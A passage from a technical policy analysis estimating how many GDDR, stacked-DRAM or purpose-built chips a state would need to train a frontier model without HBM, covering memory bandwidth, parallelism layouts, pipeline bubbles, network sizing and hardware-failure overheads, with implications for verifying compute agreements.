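The share falls as models get wider, which favours a frontier run. If the reference model has 155 layers and a width of 32,768, which is one plausible shape, these steps would add about 0.5% on the RTX 5090 and about 0.9% on the H200. A purpose-built chip would lose 2.5% with GDDR7 and 3.7% with LPDDR5X. For Luo and colleagues' model, which has a width of 2,048, the same formula gives 8.5% on the RTX 5090. They also found that a narrow model makes the memory limit worse, so measurements on small models somewhat exaggerate the problem for a large one.

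The intensity of attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, depends on the software. Attention compares every token in a sequence with every other and produces a large matrix of scores. If the chip writes this matrix to memory and reads it back, the intensity is about 64 (for a typical size of 128 numbers per attention head), which is too low for any chip in the table. FlashAttention, a widely used program, keeps the scores on the die, which raises the intensity to about 1,000 for sequences of 4,096 tokens and higher for longer ones.

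Sparse models are a more serious problem. Ma and Patterson give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to eight of its 256 experts (separate blocks of parameters). If a chip works on 8,192 tokens, each expert gets 256 on average, and its matrices are only 7,168 by 2,048. The resulting intensity of about 220 is just enough for the H200 and plenty for the RTX 5090, but too little for the RTX PRO 6000. A purpose-built chip would reach at most 40% of its peak on these multiplications with GDDR7 and 27% with LPDDR5X. Tokens also spread unevenly, so many experts get fewer than the average.

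A developer can fix this by placing each expert on one chip and sending it tokens from many other chips. With tokens from eight chips, each expert gets 2,048 tokens and the intensity rises to about 900, which is enough for every chip in the table. This moves the traffic from memory to the network, and most of these cards also have weak networking. The dense reference run avoids the problem, but a state copying current practice would probably train a sparse model.

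Shorter number formats also narrow the margin. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the peak speed, and with it the critical intensity, but the intensity of a large multiplication rises only 50% because the result stays in 16 bits. Converting the numbers also adds memory traffic. Luo and colleagues ran 72% of their operations in 8 bits, which could at best have made training 1.56 times as fast, but in a test at a similar scale they measured 1.36 times. Memory probably accounts for part of the difference, though the margin in BF16 is wide enough that 8-bit training was still faster.

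Reinforcement learning is different because generating text depends on memory bandwidth throughout. Matching the bandwidth of one H200 takes 2.7 RTX 5090s. A state that had already bought 4.7 of them per H200 for pre-training would therefore have more bandwidth than its rival, although it would have to spread the model over more cards. An estimate based on pre-training alone doesn't understate the penalty for the RTX 5090, but it does for the RTX PRO 6000, where the number of cards needed per H200 rises from 2.0 to 2.7. The penalty would rise most for a purpose-built chip, from about 1.1 to 2.7 with GDDR7 and 3.9 with LPDDR5X.

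### DRAM bonded onto the processor

All the candidates so far have slower memory than the H200. The DF1000, made by the Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin, has faster memory and no HBM. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) reports the company's specifications as 520 trillion FLOP per second in BF16 and 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a third more than the H200's. The company expected to begin shipping the DF1000 by the end of 2026.

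Dongfang Suanxin puts the DRAM on top of the processor instead of beside it, so connections can cover the whole face of the die. 快科技's *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026) reports that the company uses hybrid bonding, which joins two wafers directly at points less than a micrometre apart, and that the whole supply chain is Chinese, from the 14-nanometre wafers to the bonding.

The company is marketing the chip for training as well as inference. 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026) lists an eight-chip server, a 64-chip machine rated at 33,000 trillion FLOP per second and a 128-chip cluster, along with software for distributed training. At equal utilisation, a run would need 1.9 DF1000s to replace each H200, or about 278,000 for the reference run. Memory bandwidth would not be a concern, since the critical intensity is 81.

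It is doubtful that the chip will sustain its stated peak. That peak is 1.7 times the A100's throughput on a process a full generation older, which would take a great deal of silicon, and neither 快科技 article gives a power figure. Heat is the likely problem. Ma and Patterson note that a stacked chip has less surface to cool, and that designers can compensate by running the processor at a lower clock speed and voltage. They suggest this for text generation, where the processor does little arithmetic per byte. In training, the arithmetic units are busy most of the time, so a slower clock means the run needs more chips.

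The planned successors would close the gap with the H200 if they arrive as described. ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026) reports that a DF2000 is planned for around 2027, still at 14 nanometres, with 1,000 trillion FLOP per second and up to 15 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A DF3000, planned for 2028, would double the throughput.

Inspectors who count HBM stacks would find none in the DF1000, even though the chip has everything that makes HBM useful for AI. An agreement could cover such chips by limiting memory bandwidth per chip, whatever the packaging, and by monitoring hybrid-bonding lines as well as HBM plants. Without these terms, a state that could make the chips in volume would face a penalty for its older process but almost none for lacking HBM.

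## Fitting the model into smaller memories

Most chips without HBM have less memory capacity than an H200, so a developer has to spread the model over more of them. Chips that share a model spend part of their time exchanging data or waiting for one another, and a state needs extra chips to make up for that lost time.

### Counting the bytes

A training run stores much more than the parameters. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a common way of spreading this data over many chips, counts 16 bytes per parameter. The parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, and its gradient takes another two. The Adam optimizer adds 12 bytes for two 32-bit running averages and a 32-bit copy of the parameter, which is kept so that small updates aren't lost to rounding.

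At 16 bytes each, the 2 trillion parameters of the reference run need 32 TB, which takes at least 227 H200s, 334 cards with 96 GB, or 1,000 cards with 32 GB. The 290-billion-parameter model for a limited breach needs 4.6 TB, or at least 33, 49 or 145 of the same chips, respectively. Unlike these cards, a purpose-built chip with LPDDR has nearly twice as much memory as an H200, with 256 GB in sixteen packages.

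The number of bytes per parameter depends on the software. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the 32-bit copy and needs 12. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps that copy, also stores gradients in 32 bits, and needs about 20. The reference run could therefore need 24 to 40 TB.

The difficulty with smaller memories is getting the right piece of the model and the right data onto each chip at the right moment. Total capacity is never the problem, because the arithmetic already requires so many chips. If the state uses RTX PRO 6000 cards at 30% utilisation, lowered from the 40% assumed so far to allow for their slower links, it needs about 383,000 of them. Together they hold 37 petabytes, over a thousand times what the model needs.

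### Intermediate results

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which engineers call activations, so the chips have to keep them in the meantime. For a standard design in 16-bit numbers, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derive the memory for one layer:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)

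Here s is the sequence length in tokens, b the number of sequences, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads. The shape assumed earlier for the reference model has 155 layers and a width of 32,768, and therefore 256 heads of 128 numbers each. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives 95 GB for one layer, about as much as an RTX PRO 6000 can hold.

Nearly all of that is the second term, which comes from the matrices of attention scores. FlashAttention never stores them, so only the first term remains, at 9.1 GB per layer. The 155 layers together still need 1.4 TB for each sequence in progress.

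### Ways to split the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, called a replica, and trains it on different sequences. At the end of each batch, the chips sum the gradients from all replicas in an exchange called an all-reduce, so that every copy gets the same update.

Keeping all 16 bytes per parameter in every replica is wasteful, and *ZeRO* removes the duplication in three steps. If N replicas divide the optimizer's data among themselves, each stores 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter, or about 4 when N is large. Dividing the gradients too reduces this to about 2. Neither step adds traffic. Dividing the parameters as well leaves only 16/N bytes, but each chip must then fetch every layer from the others just before using it, which increases traffic by half.

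That last step, full sharding, would let even the smallest cards hold their share of any model. It is too slow for the reference run because each card would have to send about 12 TB per batch. An RTX PRO 6000 can send 64 GB a second at best, so sending that much would take more than three minutes, while the whole batch should take about ten seconds. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) also finds full sharding inefficient on slow networks or with small batches.

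Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across cards. Each card computes part of the result, and the cards must combine their parts before continuing. This takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for every sequence.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. Each card or group of cards holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. It passes its output to the next stage and later receives a gradient back. Expert parallelism, described earlier for sparse models, sends each token to the chips that hold its experts and then sends the results back. The backward pass repeats both transfers.

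The table gives the traffic for 16-bit numbers. It follows *ZeRO* for data parallelism and *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) for tensor and pipeline parallelism. In the formulas, P is the number of parameters a card holds, x is sequence length times width (268 million for the reference run), t is the number of cards that share a layer, and k is the number of experts each token visits.

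| Method | What it divides | How often cards exchange data | Bytes each card sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Once per batch | 4P per batch |
| Data parallelism with full sharding | The batch and everything stored | At every layer, in both passes | 6 × all parameters per batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Each layer | Four times per layer for every sequence | 16x(t − 1)/t per layer |
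| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers | Twice per stage for every sequence | 2x forward, 2x back |
| Expert parallelism | The experts | Four times per layer for every sequence | About 8kx per layer |

When each layer is split across eight cards, tensor parallelism requires each card in the reference run to send 3.8 GB per layer for each sequence. Pipeline parallelism requires 0.5 GB to pass a sequence to the next stage, however many layers the stage contains, and the eight cards can split that transfer equally. *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for training on gaming cards, also ranks tensor parallelism as the heaviest user of the network and pipeline parallelism as the lightest.

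Timing matters as well as volume. The cards need the result of a tensor-parallel exchange straight away, so it is hard to hide behind other work. If nothing overlaps, the exchanges lengthen the arithmetic by this share:

added time ≈ 2(t − 1) × peak ÷ (9 × width × link speed)

When the reference model is split eight ways, sending data takes 10% as long as computing on H200s, 16% on RTX 5090s and 37% on RTX PRO 6000s, assuming that every link runs at full speed. Gaming cards in one server share some of their connections, so their real figures would be higher. Splitting a layer across servers would be slower still. At a tenth of the link speed, an RTX PRO 6000 would spend nearly four times as long sending data as computing. Tensor groups therefore usually stay within one server, which typically has eight cards.

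Width is in the denominator, so the overhead is smaller for a large model than for a small one. Sun and colleagues left tensor parallelism out of their experiments because the links between their RTX 4090s were too slow. The formula gives about 160% for their 13-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 5,120, and this supports their decision. A frontier model is more than six times as wide, so splitting its layers over the same kind of link adds substantial overhead but is workable.

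Sparse models lose this advantage. The experts in DeepSeek-V3 do about 4,600 operations for every byte a card sends, compared with about 21,000 for the dense reference model with eight-way tensor parallelism. To run DeepSeek-V3's experts at its peak speed, an RTX PRO 6000 would have to send 109 GB a second, but its limit is 64. An H200 would have to send 215 GB a second and can send 450 within a server. Sending 8-bit numbers would halve both requirements and bring the RTX PRO 6000 just within its limit.

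### A layout for 383,000 cards

A natural first attempt for the reference run is to split each layer across the eight cards of a server and divide the model into 100 stages, so that one replica takes 800 cards. Each card stores 40 GB of the model, which leaves more than half its memory for activations. The 383,000 cards make up about 480 replicas.

A batch of 50 million tokens contains about 6,100 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so each replica gets 13. This leaves the pipeline nearly empty. When a batch begins, the last stage has to wait while the first sequence passes through the other 99. When the batch ends, the first stage waits for the last gradients to come back, and it can't start on the next batch until the parameters have changed. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. With m sequences and p equally fast stages, the idle share of the total time is:

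idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 13 sequences and 100 stages, each stage would be idle for 99 ÷ 112, or 88%, of the time. (The Megatron-LM work divides idle time by working time instead, which here gives 7.6.) The 155 layers also don't divide evenly into 100 stages. Some stages would hold two layers and others one, and the two-layer stages would limit the speed of the whole pipeline.

Using fewer stages still leaves the cards idle most of the time. With 31 stages of five layers each, a replica takes 248 cards. Storing all 16 bytes per parameter would take 129 GB per card, which is too much, but splitting the optimizer's data across the replicas reduces this to 32 GB. However, there are now about 1,540 replicas, so each gets only four sequences, and the idle share is 30 ÷ 34, or 88%.

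About one card in eight is busy, however many stages there are. This is because there are 63 cards for every sequence in the batch, and only one stage of eight cards can work on a sequence at a time. To keep a larger share busy, more cards must work on the same sequence at once.

Sun and colleagues achieve this by cutting each sequence into slices. A token depends only on the tokens before it, so a stage can pass on the first slice and begin the second while the next stage works on the first. Slicing adds no traffic. Interleaving reduces the bubble further. Each card holds five layers spread through the model, such as layers 1, 32, 63, 94 and 125, instead of five neighbouring ones, and every slice goes through the whole pipeline five times. Each trip takes a fifth as long, so the pipeline fills five times as fast, but the traffic between stages is five times as large.

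Fewer stages do help here, because a card can only interleave if it holds several layers. The usual form of interleaving also requires the number of sequences to be a multiple of the number of stages, which rules it out for four sequences and 31 stages. Sun and colleagues' schedule works with slices and has no such restriction. As long as there are at least as many slices in total as stages, its idle share is:

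idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (sequences × slices × groups + stages − 1)

where "slices" means slices per sequence and "groups" is the number of separate groups of layers on each card.

| Stages | Sequences per replica | Slices per sequence | Groups per card | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 31 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 31 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 48% |
| 31 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 16% |
| 31 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 9% |

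Thin slices make the matrix multiplications less efficient. In Sun and colleagues' tests, cutting 4,096-token sequences into eight slices slowed each layer by 12.6%. The loss should be smaller in the reference run, because its matrices are much larger and eight slices would have 1,024 tokens each, twice as many as in those tests. The arithmetic intensity would be about 800 operations per byte with eight slices and 450 with sixteen, both above the 280 that an RTX PRO 6000 needs. Training on shorter sequences would shrink the bubble in the same way, but the model would be trained less on long texts.

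The 16% is still an estimate. The formula assumes that all stages take equally long and that transfers take no time. Sun and colleagues tested their schedule on 64 cards and imitated larger clusters by shrinking the batch. As the batch shrank, the schedule's advantage over the best alternative grew from 1.36 times to 1.68 times, which suggests that slicing helps most where the bubble is worst.

In the 31-stage layout with eight slices, each card sends about 75 GB per batch for tensor parallelism, 32 GB for data parallelism and less than 3 GB for the pipeline. The tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the server. The rest crosses the network, where cards in the same server may have to share a connection. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) calculates that in the worst case, all the cards in a server split the bandwidth equally.

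### What this adds to the penalty

An H200 cluster has the same problem, but less severely. Its 146,000 chips share the same 6,100 sequences, or 24 chips per sequence. With the same 31 stages, eight slices and five groups, it would be idle about 7% of the time, compared with 16% for the RTX PRO 6000s. The difference adds about 11% to the number of cards the state needs.

The number of chips causes most of this loss, and the size of their memories matters less. At 40% utilisation, training on the purpose-built chip described earlier would take 26 chips per sequence, almost the same as on the H200, so it would lose almost nothing extra.

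The RTX 5090 does worst because it is slow and has little memory. At 30% utilisation, the reference run would need about 921,000 cards, or 151 per sequence. With only 32 GB per card, 31 stages are too few to hold the model, so the state might use 78 stages of mostly two layers each. Even if it cut every sequence into 32 slices, the cards would be idle 23% of the time. Each slice would be only 256 tokens long, but that still gives an intensity of about 240, well above the 116 this card needs.

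### The largest useful batch

A larger batch would fill the pipeline without these tricks, but beyond a certain size it wastes computation. Each batch gives an estimate of the direction in which the parameters should change. Doubling a small batch improves this estimate enough that the run needs about half as many updates, so the total number of tokens stays about the same. When the batch is already very large, doubling it improves the estimate only slightly, and most of the extra tokens are wasted.

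Researchers call the size at which this waste becomes serious the critical batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a measured rule for it:

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For 42 trillion tokens, this gives 58 million tokens per batch. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies the same rule but lowers the result by 20% for safety, which would give 46 million here. The 50 million assumed for the reference run is between the two.

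The rule comes from a model of 302 million parameters, nearly 7,000 times smaller than the reference model. That difference may not matter much, because *Power Lines* reports that the critical batch size hardly changes with the number of parameters if the number of training tokens stays the same, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise attributes its growth mostly to the tokens. But the rule is also being extrapolated to far more training tokens, and developers have been more cautious in practice. Most of the large training studies that Singh and colleagues list used batches of 20 million tokens or fewer. The one exception, a Google benchmark that used 417 million, measured speed. If 20 million were the limit, 157 RTX PRO 6000s would have to share each sequence instead of 63.

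*Power Lines* defines the critical batch size as the point at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. By that definition, going from 50 to 100 million tokens per batch would require about 46% more tokens to reach the same quality. The larger batch would be worth it in the first layout, where the cards are idle 88% of the time, because they would process tokens about 1.8 times as fast. In the sliced layout, the state would lose far more than it gained, because the idle share would fall only from 16% to 9%. The 46% is rough because the rule comes from other researchers, who may have tolerated less waste at the critical size. If so, the actual increase would be smaller.

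The limit on batch size also makes a slow run more efficient than a fast one. Over 200 days the state needs only half as many cards, so each replica can have eight sequences instead of four. The idle share falls to 9%, and each card does about 9% more work per day.

The pipeline bubble is a minor problem for a limited breach. With 5.8 trillion training tokens, the rule allows batches of about 23 million tokens, or 2,800 sequences. A run on about 7,700 RTX PRO 6000s would therefore have fewer than three cards per sequence. Even without slicing, a ten-stage pipeline with 30 sequences and ordinary interleaving in three groups would be idle 9% of the time.

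### Recomputing instead of storing

In the limited breach, the problem is instead finding room for activations. Tensor parallelism divides them among the cards that share a layer, if the software also splits the small operations that come between the matrix multiplications. Adding pipeline stages doesn't help. With 18 stages, the first stage must start 18 sequences before it receives the gradients for the first sequence. It holds an eighteenth of the layers but stores activations for 18 sequences, so it stores as much as one sequence would produce in the whole model.

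A 290-billion-parameter model might have 90 layers and a width of 16,384. Each card in the first stage then needs 51 GB for activations with eight-way tensor parallelism. A 96 GB card has room for this but a 32 GB card doesn't. (The reference run escapes the problem because it has so few sequences per replica. In the layout with 31 stages, activations take about 23 GB per card.)

A developer can save memory by discarding activations in the forward pass and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. Full recomputation keeps only the input to each layer. The forward pass is a third of the normal arithmetic, so repeating it increases the total by a third. In Korthikanti and colleagues' tests on models of 530 billion and 1 trillion parameters, full recomputation added 36% to the time. Recomputing only the attention scores and the steps around them, which take a lot of memory but little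 arithmetic, added 2%.

Full recomputation would reduce the 51 GB to 24 GB. The card's share of the model takes another 8 GB, which would fill a 32 GB card and leave no room for anything else. If the eight cards also divide the stored inputs among themselves, each holds only 3 GB of them, but traffic between the cards increases.

Slicing is usually the better choice, because a card stores activations for slices instead of whole sequences. By Sun and colleagues' formula, eight slices would cut the 51 GB to about 9 GB without recomputation. When they trained a 34-billion-parameter model on 24 GB cards, their schedule used sixteen slices to avoid the recomputation that the best conventional schedule needed. A state that has to use full recomputation needs about a third more cards, so the choice of schedule can matter more than the difference between GDDR and HBM.

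Lin, Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese AI chip maker Biren, combine several of these methods in *Enhancing Memory Efficiency in Large Language Model Training Through Chronos-aware Pipeline Parallelism* (2025). They treat HBM as a small, fast cache for the data needed soonest. Their schedule starts each backward pass as early as possible, recomputes the activations that would otherwise stay in memory longest, and moves part of the optimizer's work to ordinary processors. On up to 64 chips, they trained models 2.4 times as large as a standard schedule allows, at similar speed. They developed this approach for chips with too little HBM, but it would work equally well on chips with none.

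### Keeping the model in ordinary server memory

A server also has host memory, which is cheap, ordinary DRAM attached to its main processor, and often has far more of it than its accelerators' combined memory. Yuan and colleagues' MegaTrain stores the whole model there and uses the accelerator's memory only for the layers in use. While the accelerator works on one layer, the system copies in the next. Gradients go back to the host, where the main processor does the optimizer update. When Yuan and colleagues turned off the overlap between copying and computing, training speed fell by 31%.

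Copying a layer takes the same time however many tokens the accelerator then processes with it. In the forward pass, each parameter takes two bytes to copy and two operations per token, so the copying stays hidden if:

tokens per copy ≥ peak throughput ÷ link speed

The same roofline test applies, with the bandwidth of the link to the host in place of memory bandwidth. To pass it, an RTX 5090 needs about 3,300 tokens and an RTX PRO 6000 about 7,900, both fewer than one sequence in the reference run contains.

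MegaTrain trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. It also ran a 14-billion-parameter model on older cards with GDDR memory. An RTX A6000 with 48 GB sustained 57 trillion operations a second, or 37% of its nominal peak, and an RTX 3090 with 24 GB sustained 30 trillion, or 21%, over a link half as fast. On a chip with HBM, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model 1.84 times as fast as an established system that also uses host memory.

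Yuan and colleagues tested only single accelerators, and only on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. One accelerator is too slow for a large run, even if the model fits in its memory. A single RTX PRO 6000 at 40% utilisation would need nearly 1,600 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

RoundPipe, the system by Luo, Gao and colleagues, extends the idea to the eight cards of a server. Since the layers are in host memory, any card can work on any stage, and RoundPipe assigns stages to the cards in turn. To make the stages more even, it typically groups three layers into a forward stage and gives each layer its own backward stage, because a backward pass with recomputation takes about three times as long as a forward pass. Cards can also start the next batch before the optimizer has finished with the previous one, using parameters that are one update old. Together these measures reduced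 the simulated bubble to less than 4.5%.

On a server with eight RTX 4090s, RoundPipe trained models 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best alternative, across sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The server reached at least 76% of the speed of existing systems on eight A800s, a data-centre chip with HBM, and cost less than a third as much to rent. At this scale, good software can make up for most of the disadvantage of a gaming card's smaller memory and slower links.

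These results don't carry over directly to a larger run. Luo, Gao and colleagues describe how RoundPipe could work across servers but tested it on only one. At 20 bytes per parameter, a 290-billion-parameter model needs 5.8 TB of host memory. Most servers have less than that, so several would have to share each copy of the model. RoundPipe also needs at least as many sequences at a time as it has cards. A limited breach on about 960 servers would give each server only three sequences of 8,192 tokens, or nearly twelve if the sequences were 2,048 tokens long.

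Offloading data to host memory does little for the reference run, because the optimizer's data takes only about 60 MB per card once it is split across the run's 1,540 replicas. Offloading helps most when a state has few accelerators and many ordinary servers, as it might when fine-tuning a stolen or openly available model at a small hidden site.

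## Sizing the network and allowing for failures

The reference run processes a batch about every ten seconds. In that time, each card in the 31-stage layout for 383,000 RTX PRO 6000 cards has to send 75 GB to other cards in its server and about 35 GB to other servers. Short, very fast links carry traffic between chips inside a server or rack, and a separate, wider network of cables and switches carries traffic between servers.

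### Links inside a server

An H200 can send 450 GB a second to the other chips in its server over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, NVLink joins 72 chips. Graphics cards use PCIe, the standard slot for plug-in cards, which carries at most 64 GB a second each way.

Fast links don't depend on HBM, because their circuits are on the processor die, along the edges that memory leaves free. Moore Threads' S4000 has GDDR6 and nearly twice the link speed of an RTX card, and the DF1000's stated link speed equals the H200's. A purpose-built chip could therefore exchange data as fast as the baseline, but a state that buys graphics cards is limited to PCIe.

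In practice the cards don't reach the PCIe limit. Nvidia's driver blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, so the data has to go through the server's main memory. Luo and colleagues modified the driver on their RTX 5090 servers, which raised the one-way speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 GB a second. An all-reduce among all eight cards still ran at only 27 GB a second, up from 15. It ran at 46 among the four cards attached to one of the server's two main processors, so the connection between the processors is probably the bottleneck.

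RTX PRO 6000s have the same PCIe link. At 27 GB a second, they would spend 2.7 seconds of every ten sending the 75 GB, compared with about 0.4 seconds for tensor parallelism on H200s. Splitting each layer over four cards instead of eight would cut the 2.7 seconds to 0.7. The model and its activations would then fill about 87 of each card's 96 GB, and each card would send nearly twice as much over the wider network.

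### Counting switches and optical modules

A server joins the wider network through network adapters, each of which plugs into a switch, a device that passes data between its ports. No switch has enough ports for a large cluster, so engineers stack them in tiers. In the standard arrangement, a fat tree, each switch below the top tier uses half its ports for connections downward and half for connections upward, so that any adapter can send to any other at full speed. For L tiers of switches with k ports each:

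adapters connected = 2 × (k ÷ 2)^L

switches per adapter = (2L − 1) ÷ k

With three tiers the first formula gives k³/4, the figure in *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026).

Nvidia's SN5610 switch has 64 ports of 800 gigabits a second. These can serve as 128 ports of 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, the usual speed of an H200's network adapter. Two tiers of these switches can connect up to 8,192 adapters, and three tiers up to 524,288. The switch draws 900 watts with copper cables and 2,080 watts with 64 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for longer distances, so each module uses about 18 watts.

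In a three-tier network, a thousand adapters need 39 switches, which hold about 2,500 modules and draw 81 kilowatts. The adapters need another thousand modules that run at half the speed. If those use half the power, they add 9 kilowatts, for a total of 90 kilowatts, or 90 watts per adapter. This excludes the adapters' own consumption, which usually counts as server power. The modules here draw about 440 watts for a server with eight adapters. As a check, an Nvidia (2025) presentation gives 40 megawatts of optical modules for 100,000 AI servers, or 400 watts per server.

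An H200 server typically has one adapter per chip, while Luo and colleagues shared one among eight cards. The table compares several three-tier arrangements. The last column is the time a card needs to send its data to other servers if the adapters run at full speed.

| Cluster | Chips per adapter | Adapters | Switches | Optical modules | Network power | Sending time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
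| 146,000 H200s | 1 | 146,000 | 5,700 | 511,000 | 13 MW | 0.8 s |
| 383,000 RTX PRO 6000s | 1 | 383,000 | 15,000 | 1.34 million | 35 MW | 0.7 s |
| 383,000 RTX PRO 6000s | 4 | 96,000 | 3,700 | 335,000 | 9 MW | 2.8 s |
| 383,000 RTX PRO 6000s | 8 | 48,000 | 1,900 | 168,000 | 4 MW | 5.6 s |

With one adapter per chip, the network grows in proportion to the number of chips, to 2.6 times the baseline. It draws 15% as much power as the cards, compared with 13% for the H200s, so it hardly changes the energy penalty.

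A state could buy fewer adapters, but it would probably lose more than it saved. Sharing one adapter among four cards saves 26 megawatts. But most of the traffic between servers comes at the end of a batch, when the cards have little left to compute. If none of the sending overlaps with computing, each batch takes about a fifth longer, and the extra cards needed to finish on time would draw 46 megawatts. Sharing one adapter among eight cards may not work. Luo and colleagues measured 20 GB a second in an all-reduce across three servers, against a nominal 50 GB a second, even after removing another software restriction. At that speed the sending would take 14 seconds, longer than the batch.

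Tests on small models can understate the network bandwidth a large run needs. In *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining*, Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues (2025) found that training speed rose roughly in proportion to the number of servers, up to 128, over links of only 25 gigabits a second. Their largest model had 350 million parameters, so each chip had only about 1.4 GB of gradients to exchange per batch, compared with 32 GB for each card in the reference run.

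The number of switches rises faster than the number of chips once the network needs another tier. Three tiers can connect up to 3.6 times the baseline's 146,000 adapters. With one adapter each, the 921,000 RTX 5090s, 6.3 times the baseline's chip count, would need a fourth tier and about 50,000 switches, 8.8 times as many as the baseline. Each of these cards holds a smaller piece of the model and sends less data, so four could share an adapter and still finish sending in about 1.1 seconds. The network would then need only three tiers and 9,000 switches.

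### Cheaper and more efficient networks

Real clusters rarely have full-speed connections between all their chips. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, describe islands of chips with full-speed connections inside and slower ones between them. Data parallelism tolerates the slower connections best. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that in Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs, capacity is 2.8 times lower between zones than within them. In the network used for Llama 3, it was seven times lower. Reducing capacity in the top tier by a factor of 2.8 would save about a quarter of the switches.

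Another saving comes from splitting each adapter's connection into several slower ones. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft do this in their largest clusters. At 100 gigabits per port, the same switch has 512 ports, so two tiers can connect 131,072 adapters through several parallel networks. This design needs three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical modules as a three-tier network. The H200 baseline is slightly too large for it, but 383,000 cards would fit if every four shared one adapter.

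Copper cables between servers and nearby switches would save about 18 of the 90 watts per adapter. Newer optics, built into the switch chip's package, could save more. An Nvidia switch with 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second draws 1.96 kilowatts with these optics, compared with 3.94 kilowatts with plug-in modules. TSMC helps make the built-in optics, so a state that can't buy HBM may not be able to buy them either. Plug-in modules could also use more than the 18 watts assumed here. Nvidia elsewhere gives 25 watts per port, which would raise the network's power by about a fifth.

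### How often a run stops

In ordinary synchronous training, every chip must finish its part before the next batch can begin, so one failed chip stops the whole run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unplanned interruptions. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts this to one failure per 50,000 chip-hours.

Larger clusters may fail more often per chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in Meta's training on about 32,000 GPUs, or one per 83,000 chip-hours if each server held eight GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs, it reports a failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 chip-hours. Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026) quotes another Meta study that projects 0.23 hours between failures for 131,072 GPUs, also about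 one per 30,000 chip-hours.

Dividing the chip-hours per failure by the number of chips gives the time between failures. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the H200 baseline would fail every 21 minutes and the 383,000 RTX PRO 6000s every 7.8 minutes. At one per 30,000, the intervals would be 12 and 4.7 minutes.

### Saving progress

To avoid starting over, developers regularly save the state of the run in a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Epoch AI gives the share of time lost as:

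share lost = save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)

A training run loses the least time to checkpoints and repeated work when the interval between checkpoints is √(2 × save time × time between failures). For Llama 3.1, Epoch AI estimates that a save took 2.5 seconds, the best interval was about four minutes, and checkpoints and repeated work took up 2.1% of the time.

The reference model has five times as many parameters, so saving it to equally fast storage would take about 12 seconds. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the H200s would lose 14% of their time and the RTX PRO 6000s 23%. Keeping copies in the memory of other chips avoids most of this loss. Each card has only about 60 MB of optimizer data to copy, which takes a small fraction of a second. The run can therefore save after every batch and lose only a few seconds of work when a chip fails.

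### Getting started again

Restarting takes much longer. Salpekar and colleagues needed up to ten minutes to restart on about 100,000 GPUs, even with spare GPUs available. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left eight minutes of each interval for training, or 44%. Part of the delay grows with the size of the cluster. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

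A run on 383,000 cards would therefore make no progress with this method, because the next failure would usually come before the restart finished. *SPARe* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of very large clusters with long restarts. A run that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps in the time that runs using other methods took to finish.

Salpekar and colleagues restart only the replica that contains the failed chip while the others continue with the next batch. This cut the delay for the whole run to three minutes and raised useful time from 44% to 80%. They extrapolated from tests on 256 GPUs that the missing data would not significantly harm the finished model.

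The next table shows the share of time spent on useful work for different delays per failure. The lower figure in each range is for an assumed failure rate of one per 30,000 chip-hours, and the higher figure is for one per 50,000.

| Cluster | Time between failures | 10-minute delay | 3-minute delay | 30-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146,000 H200s | 12–21 min | 19–51% | 76–85% | 96–98% |
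| 383,000 RTX PRO 6000s | 4.7–7.8 min | 0% | 36–62% | 89–94% |
| 921,000 RTX 5090s | 2.0–3.3 min | 0% | 0–8% | 74–85% |

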